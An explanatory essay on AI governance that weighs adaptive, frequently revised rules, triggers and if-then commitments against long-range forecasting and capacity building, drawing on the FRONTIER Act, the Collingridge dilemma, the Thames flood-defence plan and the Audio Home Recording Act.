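# How far adaptive policy can replace long-range forecasts in AI governance

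## The question and the terms it needs

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have to govern systems that nobody has built yet. A bill can take years to pass, and the resulting law may stay in force for decades, while the leading companies replace their models within months. Legislatures therefore have to decide whether and how to regulate the developers of the most capable models without knowing what those models will be able to do.

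The United States Congress faces this choice in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July. The bill would make large developers publish their procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model counts as a "frontier model" under the bill if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model.

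That number depends on a forecast, because the threshold is useful only if dangerous models continue to be the ones trained with heavy computation. Within five months there was reason to doubt this. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models the AI company Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring computation. Models below the threshold would escape the duties the bill applies to each model, although the bill would still cover their developer if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. The bill requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review the threshold at least every two years, but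 the Under Secretary could only raise it, and lowering it would take another Act of Congress.

A legislature can cope with this sort of ignorance in two ways. One is to predict the long run and legislate for the world it expects. This requires a long-range forecast, a prediction about AI or its effects roughly five or more years ahead. Legislating early puts the rule in place before the harm, but the forecast may be wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

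Or the legislature can look a short way ahead and keep revising. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, and this approach needs only short-horizon forecasts, which cover months to about two years and which forecasters check and remake often. Adaptive policy is policy designed for such revision, with monitoring, set occasions for review and the legal power to revise. A law can easily have some of these without the others. California's law on frontier AI uses the same 10^26 line and, as the legal publisher JD Supra explains, directs a state department to review the definitions every year and submit recommendations, but these have no effect until somebody with the power to amend the law acts on them. Planned adaptation is a more demanding version of adaptive policy, in which the rule-maker commits beforehand to re-examine a rule and also organises the research that the review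 will need.

The question is which decisions can rely on short-range revision instead of a long-range forecast. It is about decisions rather than whole laws because one law usually contains several decisions, and some are easier to revise than others. In the FRONTIER Act, the size of the compute threshold is one decision, and whether to create a new class of licensed outside verifiers is another. An agency could change the threshold far more easily than it could disband an industry that had grown up around the licences. Revision can replace a long-range forecast when a rule-maker who looks two years ahead and corrects mistakes as they appear gets results about as good as those of a rule-maker who planned on the forecast. The fair comparison is with long-range forecasts that people can actually make, since perfect foresight, which nobody has, would always beat revision.

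### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave it its best-known form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that people can still steer a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

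Collingridge's own illustration was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is hard, partly because technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses a political reason as well, that a widely used technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

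Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction. Collingridge thought this hopeless for a new technology, since the people deciding cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "corrigible", in Collingridge's term, if a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and takes little time or money to fix. Adaptive policy extends this idea from choices about technology to the rules themselves.

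Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that without some prediction nobody can say how much to spend on it, or where. A government in 1908 that wanted to be able to correct mistakes about the car would not have known to monitor the air, and had no means of doing so. Croy concludes that useful prediction comes in degrees and that the right strategy depends on the degree available. This seems correct, and it means that adaptive policy cannot replace forecasting altogether. It can at most reduce how far ahead forecasts have to be good. Winter and Bullock, who are sceptical of prediction, concede this, since their own proposal rests on the predictions that enormously consequential AI may arrive and that it would have both civilian and military uses.

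Regulators have also done better in practice than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, most of them with new technologies whose risks worked through familiar mechanisms. For example, a new industrial process may be poorly understood even though the chemistry of its emissions is well known. Regulators acted late on such risks, then caught up. The article counts this as success only if the environment does not suffer sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. It also lists kinds of issue that have gone worse, including technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, so the record on air pollution offers only modest reassurance.

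The pacing problem is the related tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others under none. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, but faster law-making would solve only the pacing problem. A legislature that could amend its laws overnight would still not know, in a technology's early years, which amendments to make, and in the later years it would still have to disrupt something many people had come to depend on.

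### The revision loop

Collingridge pictured control as steering. In a passage that Croy quotes, a controller receives signals about how a system is behaving and adjusts its settings, and each adjustment takes time to have an effect. For AI policy, the same process has five steps, any of which can fail. Officials monitor the technology, forecast a short way ahead, decide whether to change the rule, implement any change, and observe its effects, then start again.

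Monitoring requires a measure, and one widely used measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's METR time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need far less time or more. The METR time horizon is unrelated to the forecast horizon defined above. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure.

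Monitors also need access to evidence. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. A regulator who relied on the public version would have the conclusions without most of the evidence for them. Even full access would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

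A short-horizon forecast usually extends a recent trend, so it goes wrong if the trend changes before the next review. That could happen with AI if AI systems automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate could then fit into months. In that case, a rule-maker could no longer treat two years as a short horizon.

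Decisions can stall even when everybody has the facts. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Revisions can stall even when a law provides for them. The European Union's AI Act lists grounds for revising it, including technological breakthroughs, but *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* points out that the Act lets the European Commission decide whether to propose a revision.

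One way to shorten this step is to use a trigger, a condition stated in advance that starts a review or brings a rule into force once it is met. This lets people argue about what to do before the emergency. The FRONTIER Act includes a trigger that, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days.

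Companies could adopt triggers as well. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could therefore become much more capable without activating a trigger tied to loss alone. Triggers in general have this weakness because they respond only to the quantity somebody chose to measure.

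Implementation is slow partly by design. Notice periods give companies time to comply and let the public object. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency would have to put a new compute threshold through ordinary notice and comment and publish the final regulation, and the threshold could not take effect until 180 days later.

The response lag is the time between a change in the world and a revised rule having an effect. It consists of the time needed to detect the change, decide on a revision and implement it, plus the time the revised rule then takes to work. Even an adaptive rule-maker has to forecast that far ahead.

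The last step, observing the result, is often hard because the people under a rule respond to it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists such reactions, including circumvention and backlash, among the distinctive features of regulating new technologies. If developers began to train their models just below a compute threshold, official figures would show fewer covered models, but the risk might be no lower. Results are also hard to observe when disasters are rare. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that most of the people and even institutions running nuclear power and aviation systems never go through a severe failure, so operating experience offers few direct lessons about the worst cases. A decade without a disaster after a new safety rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

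### Mistakes that revision cannot reach

Adaptive policy assumes that mistakes can still be corrected when the revised rule arrives. A decision or harm is irreversible if later action cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great difficulty or expense. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and thousands of people copy them, a later ban on publication will not remove the copies. Lock-in is a wider condition, in which institutions, power or values become so entrenched that later correction is no longer feasible. Rules can contribute to lock-in. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect, so a legislature that plans to adjust its first attempt later may struggle to do so. This is one reason to value choices that keep later choices open while information arrives, a benefit that economists call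 option value.

There are three main positions on how far revision can replace long-range forecasting. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* would make adaptive regulation the default for new technologies, with rules reviewed periodically and changed as knowledge improves. Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", under which governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Others hold that some decisions need a long-range forecast, even a poor one, because by the time better evidence arrived, the mistake would be permanent or the remedy would come too late.

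## The case for rules that are revised often

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) is the classic defence of revising policy in small steps, which officials were doing long before anybody recommended it as a method. Lindblom imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. Under the textbook "root" method, the administrator would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it served them all. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. In practice, administrators use what he called the "branch" method. They start from the existing policy, compare it with a few slightly different ones, adopt one and see what happens. Each change is small enough that experience with the old policy is still a fair guide to the new one, and the next change can correct a mistake.

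On this view, policy is "made and re-made endlessly". *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), an Acquisition Talk blog post on US defence procurement, describes the opposite practice. Once a weapons programme passes a review called Milestone B, the Department of Defense treats its requirements, costs and maintenance plans as settled, as though no uncertainty remained.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that changing policy in small steps makes sense only if present policy is fairly satisfactory and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. AI meets these conditions poorly, because there is little existing policy to adjust and the problem changes between steps. Modern advocates of adaptive policy still favor continual revision, but most no longer require each change to be small.

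Lindblom's administrator could try any modest change, but Collingridge would have the administrator favor changes that are easier to correct, even if the resulting policy is somewhat worse.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, extended the argument from policies to dangers in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Money spent on preventing a predicted danger is largely wasted if the prediction is wrong, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against almost any danger. He also argued that a society that permits no trial without proof of safety gives up the chance to learn from errors how to be safe. He still recommended anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. The preference for resilience assumes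 that society survives its errors in good enough shape to learn from them.

The record of formal attempts to anticipate risks gives Wildavsky some support. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely given decision-makers the advance knowledge they were meant to provide. Instead, assessors have turned to easier questions, or the assessments have become mostly procedural. But resilience does not have to mean acting late. Marchant and Stevens (2017) include "procedural resilience" among their resilience measures for emerging technologies, meaning a way of making decisions that helps officials notice problems early and adapt.

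### What the default would involve

The law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener make the general case in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*. They start from four features of emerging technologies: regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, extreme outcomes are possible (both good and bad), and people react to the rules. The first two make adaptive regulation the default. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, likewise think a one-time rule suits such technologies badly, because a rule that is right when a legislature adopts it can stop being the best one as the technology's benefits and risks change.

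Extreme outcomes and companies' reactions to rules call for more than frequent revision. Rowell and Wiener would have regulators specify the extreme outcome they are worried about, then use scenarios to imagine it in advance. Where companies might evade a rule, regulators should prepare to live with some of the risk as well as try to prevent it. Using scenarios is a sizeable concession to supporters of long-range forecasting, because a regulator who writes scenarios of an AI catastrophe is thinking about the long run, even without putting a probability or a date on it. Adaptive policy is therefore a default with exceptions, and much of the disagreement with those who want long-range forecasts is about how many AI decisions fall under the exceptions.

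In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser call it a fallacy that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, an assumption that makes early regulation look dangerous. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. A government that expects to make such mistakes can act now and correct its rules later. Waiting is also a decision, because the technology develops in the meantime.

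Advocates of adaptive policy admit that governments are not set up to revise rules often. Agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so institutions tend to protect the rule once they have it. *Regulating for the future* (2025), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a "regulate-and-forget mindset" among its members and finds that they do worse at evaluating rules after adoption than at other parts of regulatory management. Advocates think better design could fix this, but a sceptic could just as well expect the rules they propose to go unreviewed too. Only the record of laws with built-in reviews, which a later section covers, can show which view is right.

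Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar, offers one such design in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, based on four principles:

- Modular rules. Liability and fundamental rights stay in primary law, which only the legislature can amend, while an agency can change technical matters such as compute thresholds more quickly.
- Distributed sensing. Companies send regulators machine-readable reports on incidents and performance continuously, instead of prose once a year.
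- Plural triggers. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups can each start a review when a preset threshold is crossed, so that no single office can block it.
- Institutional memory. Bodies that span several laws keep track of what regulators have learned, because a change to data protection or competition law also affects AI.

Schrepel derives these from complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from their parts, and from an audit of eight EU digital laws that found plenty of review clauses but little capacity to act on them. The best single piece of evidence is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Less than two years later ChatGPT appeared, and it had no single purpose to sort by. Lawmakers had not foreseen this and had to add a chapter on general-purpose models midway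 through the legislative process. They could do so fairly easily because they had not yet passed the law, so the episode is better evidence that rules need revising than that a statute in force can feasibly be revised.

The usual objection is that frequent changes make it hard for companies to plan. Schrepel's proposal partly answers this, because companies would know which parts of the law could change and what would trigger a review. Wegener (2026), in *Evidence-First Regulation*, goes further by proposing that agencies publish a learning plan with each rule, linking the rule's assumptions to scheduled reviews. Because these reviews would be non-binding, an agency would not be forced to change a good rule, but it could also ignore a review that found problems.

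### Whether slow diffusion leaves time to learn

All of this takes time, and AI's effects might arrive too soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be enough time. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from three later stages: product development, adoption by people and firms, and wider diffusion, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. Only invention has been very fast. Most benefits and harms arrive when people use a technology, so the later, slower stages determine how quickly society feels the effects.

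Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the slow diffusion of AI is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electrification hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines. Early figures for AI were consistent with this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where errors are dangerous, partly because some errors appear only in use. For example, the health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool did well in internal validation but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

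If AI takes twenty years to spread through an industry, a government that reviews its rules every two years gets about ten chances to correct them before the industry has fully reorganised around the technology. This directly answers Collingridge, because entrenchment would also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if the invention of new methods sped up without limit, so it should be tested against what happens in the wider economy. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson noted that US economic growth was still average and unemployment was still below 5%. This is weak evidence that AI is spreading slowly, because the first years of a much faster transformation might look similar in national statistics.

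The argument has a large gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A criminal with a capable model can use it the same day, without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Against misuse they rely on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They doubt that restricting access to models would gain more than a few months, because openly available models follow the leading ones so closely.

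AI companies are another exception. A developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has access, and it faces few of the obstacles that slowed factory owners. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to rely on revision for rules about AI in hiring, insurance or medicine. It is a much weaker reason to do so for rules about releasing a model with dangerous abilities, or about AI that speeds up AI research.

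Even the slower harms may be hard to regulate, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up. They think the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its technical progress, and that nobody can say what those effects will be in three to five years, even if AI capabilities stop improving. They advise regulators to react nimbly and to measure what is happening now much better than anyone does.

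### Planning without a single forecast

Reacting quickly still requires some preparation, but planners can prepare without first agreeing on what will happen. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed one method for this, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas in an ordinary analysis they start with a forecast and look for the policy that does best if the forecast is right.

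The planners first agree on their goals, the policies available, the uncertainties, and a model that connects them. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each policy does. Software then searches the failures for shared conditions, such as demand growing quickly while a new supply arrives late. The planners change the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again. At the end they have a policy that does acceptably across most of the simulated futures, and a list of conditions under which it would still fail.

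One common way to compare policies is by regret. The regret of policy p in future f is its cost, C(p, f), minus the cost of the best available policy in that future. A cautious planner can choose the policy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest. The example below uses invented costs and shows regrets in brackets. In it, a government is deciding whether to license developers of powerful AI without knowing when such systems will become dangerous.

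| Policy | Danger comes late | Danger comes early | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| License developers now | 6 (6) | 3 (0) | 6 |
| Have no rule | 0 (0) | 20 (17) | 17 |
| Require reports now and licences after a trigger | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 3 |

The trigger policy has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best policy in either future, and nobody had to estimate the probability of early danger to find this. If the planners add a third future, in which danger comes early and the trigger works too late, the trigger policy has a loss of 16 and a regret of 13 there, and licensing developers becomes the better choice. The result therefore depends heavily on which futures the planners include.

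Robust decision making replaces a forecast with a range, but somebody has to choose the range and build the model, and this is the method's main limitation for AI. Water planners have hydrology and long records, while AI policy has no comparably tested model of how a given capability leads to a given amount of harm. Thousands of runs might therefore only explore the consequences of one doubtful set of assumptions.

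Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat added a treatment of timing in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their case. For each possible action, they ask under what conditions it would stop meeting its objective. A dike of a certain height, for example, might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre. That condition is the action's tipping point, and the scenarios are used only to estimate when it would be reached, perhaps 2060 in one and 2090 in another. The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map, in which each line is an action and each station is a point where they can switch to another. They choose a preferred route, note which early choices would rule out later ones, and decide what to monitor to know when a change is approaching.

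Policymakers have to decide on the change well before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to carry out. Suppose an action fails when some indicator reaches X, its replacement takes L years to carry out, and the indicator rises by at most r a year. Policymakers then have to decide by the time the indicator reaches X − rL. L is part of the response lag. If the lag is longer or the indicator rises faster, they have to act on earlier and weaker evidence.

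### London's flood defences

London had already adopted a plan based on this reasoning to manage tidal flooding along the Thames. The Environment Agency prepared the plan, called Thames Estuary 2100, and the UK government approved it in 2012. The existing defences are the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that began operating in 1982, and more than 300 kilometres of walls and embankments. The planners did not want to commit to replacing the Barrier decades early, since a new one would be enormously expensive and might prove too small or unnecessary.

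The planners mainly assumed about 0.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a worst case in which extreme water levels rose by 2.7 metres. They then asked how much rise each option could cope with. Improving the existing system would be enough for moderate rises, larger ones would require a new barrier, and the most extreme would require a barrier with locks that could stay closed. The plan starts with maintenance and improvement, which are useful in all of these cases, and protects land that later options might need.

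The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the Barrier closes, and development on the flood plain. It checks them in an interim review every five years and reconsiders the whole plan about every ten. The 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing the long-term replacement, which has to be working by 2070.

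The planners could not do without long-range scenarios because a new barrier has a lead time of thirty years, from 2040 to 2070. In that time the sea would rise 27 centimetres if it rose evenly by 0.9 metres over a century, and 81 centimetres at the worst-case rate. To finish the new barrier in time, a planner therefore has to decide on it when the water is still either 27 or 81 centimetres below the level at which the old one becomes inadequate, and cannot know which without estimating how fast the water could rise over the next thirty years. In 2012 the planners avoided picking one scenario, but they still needed the scenarios to define the options and to know how early to choose among them.

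The Barrier's closures show how hard it can be to interpret an indicator. Engineers prefer to keep closures below about 50 a year, and a rising number could mean that the sea is getting too high for the defences. In the winter of 2013–14 the Barrier closed 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after very heavy rain. An automatic rule based on closures alone might have triggered the Barrier's replacement because of one wet winter. The Environment Agency also had nine other indicators and people to interpret them.

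The Thames is also a much easier case than AI. The sea rises by millimetres a year, and physicists understand the causes. Setting a threshold doesn't affect the sea level, whereas AI developers may change what they do to stay below one.

### Laws that change by themselves

The FRONTIER Act has a trigger for one emergency power. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes building whole laws around triggers, along with sliding scales and decision trees. A sliding scale would tighten or loosen a rule in proportion to some measure, and a decision tree would set out different laws for opposite outcomes. For example, prepared laws on extra unemployment benefits would take effect if AI destroyed jobs, and a different set would take effect if it created them. Legislators could agree on such a law while still disagreeing about the future, and companies would know in advance which rules would follow from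 each development.

If-then commitments apply the same idea to AI capabilities. Holden Karnofsky described them in general terms in an early paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability, the tests that would reveal it, and the protections that must be in place once a model has it. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get it to do so. If the protections weren't ready, the developer would have to delay deployment, or even development. If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on what to do when it does, and nobody has to adopt burdensome protections before they are needed. Skladany regards companies' existing commitments as promising but insufficient,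 because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide how much protection is enough.

Trigger laws and if-then commitments replace the problem of predicting when a danger will arrive with the problem of recognising it when it does. Somebody has to measure the condition, and the obvious candidate is the developer, which has the best access to the model but also the most to lose if the condition is met. Outside evaluators have less of a conflict of interest but often depend on the company for access, as METR did in its October assessment of Anthropic. Even a neutral evaluator can more easily prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a failed test may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt or tools. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If protections apply unless the developer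 can rule the capability out, false alarms will be common, but if they apply only after proof of danger, they may come too late.

The indicator also has to keep tracking the harm. Triggers work best where the indicator and the harm are almost the same, as with the trading curbs that followed the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The exchange records prices continuously, and the sudden price movement is itself what regulators want to stop.

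US unemployment insurance, which is close to Skladany's own example, shows what can happen when rules are not revised often. Under one widely used federal trigger, a state's unemployed workers can get extra weeks of benefits when unemployment is at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the two previous years. The comparison is a reasonable way to detect a recession. But after 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, and states began to fail the test. Congress let them compare with a third year, but that only postponed the problem. California lost the extra benefits in May 2012 with unemployment still close to 11%.

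For AI, the indicators that are easiest to verify tend to be the least closely tied to harm. Training computation is fairly easy to count, but Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggested that a developer can advance the state of the art while staying below the threshold. Capability tests are more closely tied to harm, though a good score may mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, which is weak evidence of whether it could practise law. They regard reaching a capability threshold as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects in the world, so a trigger based on capability would sometimes impose burdens when there was no harm to prevent. Counting actual injuries or losses avoids this problem, but would be too late in the case of a catastrophe.

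Legislators can reduce these risks by using several indicators, giving independent evaluators a legal right of access, and requiring officials to review the trigger on a fixed date even if nothing has activated it. They can also match the consequence to the quality of the indicator, so that a rough measure such as computation only starts an investigation and officials need stronger evidence to stop a release. Each safeguard brings back some of the discretion and delay that the trigger was supposed to remove.

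## The case for building government capacity first and regulating later

Every safeguard on a trigger needs officials who can judge a capability test, question a developer and draft a better rule, and governments are short of such people. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think that hiring and equipping them should come before most regulation. Their case for this strategy, radical optionality, rests on four assumptions:

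1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how society should best respond.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
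4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The strategy is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to worry about harming innovation and hardly at all about the cost to taxpayers. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for, given the stakes. This holds only for measures that would achieve a lot if they worked. To take invented figures, a $2 billion programme with a 5% chance of success must be worth more than $40 billion if it succeeds to justify its cost. Testing that prevented a catastrophe would easily be worth that much, but a reporting office that changed little would not. AI experts are also scarce, so a generous budget for one measure may take staff away from another.

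### What governments would do now

Most of the proposed policies would get information to the government. Winter and Bullock distinguish requirements that developers publish information (transparency) from requirements that they give it to an agency in confidence (reporting). Publication lets outside researchers check a company's work, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and security details. California and New York already have transparency laws. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety-test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

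Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. Employees could warn a federal office about a serious danger without fear of retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law, since a dangerous release may be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

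Proponents of building capacity first think hiring matters most. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they consider even the UK's spending far too low. They would establish CAISI in law, broaden its mandate, let agencies pay experts more, and perhaps create a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They also want governments to share test results with allies and write voluntary security standards for AI companies, though companies might have to meet those standards to win federal contracts. They include security because a government loses much of its control over a model once a foreign power has stolen the weights.

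Where rules already exist, Winter and Bullock want an agency to be able to update the definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. The FRONTIER Act provides only part of this flexibility, since its agency could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

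### Why frequent revision is not enough

A review every two years achieves little if nobody at the agency is competent to carry it out. Suppose an agency needs four years to recruit staff and set up secure testing, and a danger becomes clear two years before it does serious harm. If the agency starts preparing only once the danger is clear, it will be ready two years too late, however quickly it can amend its rules.

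Advocates of frequent revision would adopt an imperfect rule now and correct it later, but Winter and Bullock doubt that the correction would come. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He calls regulation "inherently path dependent" because a law commits everybody to assumptions that particular people made at a particular time. The EU's AI Act is a partial example. The AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but legislators fixed the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

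This argument is a problem for radical optionality, because the political obstacles to repealing a bad law also make it hard to pass a good one. Winter and Bullock cite the fact that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023 as a reason to expect that it would not reverse a mistake. But regulating later also requires Congress to pass a law, possibly in a hurry. Until it does, an agency could have many experts but no power to act on their findings.

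If-then rules enacted in advance would help, and Winter and Bullock recommend considering them. They leave out broader emergency powers because they fear a government would abuse them. Their package would therefore leave a government much better able to discover that a model is dangerous than to stop its developer.

### What happened to the Audio Home Recording Act

Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as their example of a failed attempt to regulate ahead of events. In 1987 Sony had introduced digital audio tape, which could make near-perfect copies of recordings, and record companies feared that people would endlessly make copies of copies. According to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), Congress put a 2% levy on digital music recorders, set between $1 and $8 a device, and shared the money among record companies, music publishers and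 artists. Congress also required recorders to allow copies of an original but block copies of those copies. In return, consumers could copy music for private use without being sued.

Consumers never took to digital audio tape. They copied music on computers, which the Act did not cover, using blank data discs that carried no levy and cost much less than the approved music discs. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026) conclude in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* that the Act's restrictions and levies had almost no effect on the music industry.

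Revenue from the levy fell more slowly than Winter and Bullock suggest. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses* records $3.7 million in royalties for 2001, nine years after Congress passed the Act. But in March 2017, the Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the previous year's royalties would not cover the cost of managing them.

Congress already knew about personal computers in 1992, though Winter and Bullock blame their arrival for the Act's failure. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) quoted a 1992 Senate report stating that a typical personal computer would fall outside the Act, and concluded that the loophole seemed deliberate. Congress could less easily have foreseen the MP3 format, which became a standard in 1993 and made songs small enough to send over the internet, or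 the file-sharing service Napster, which launched in 1999. Authors Alliance, however, argues that any technologist could have warned Congress that digital music would not stay on music equipment. If so, the Act is better evidence that legislators need expert advice than that prediction is hopeless, which still supports Winter and Bullock's remedy.

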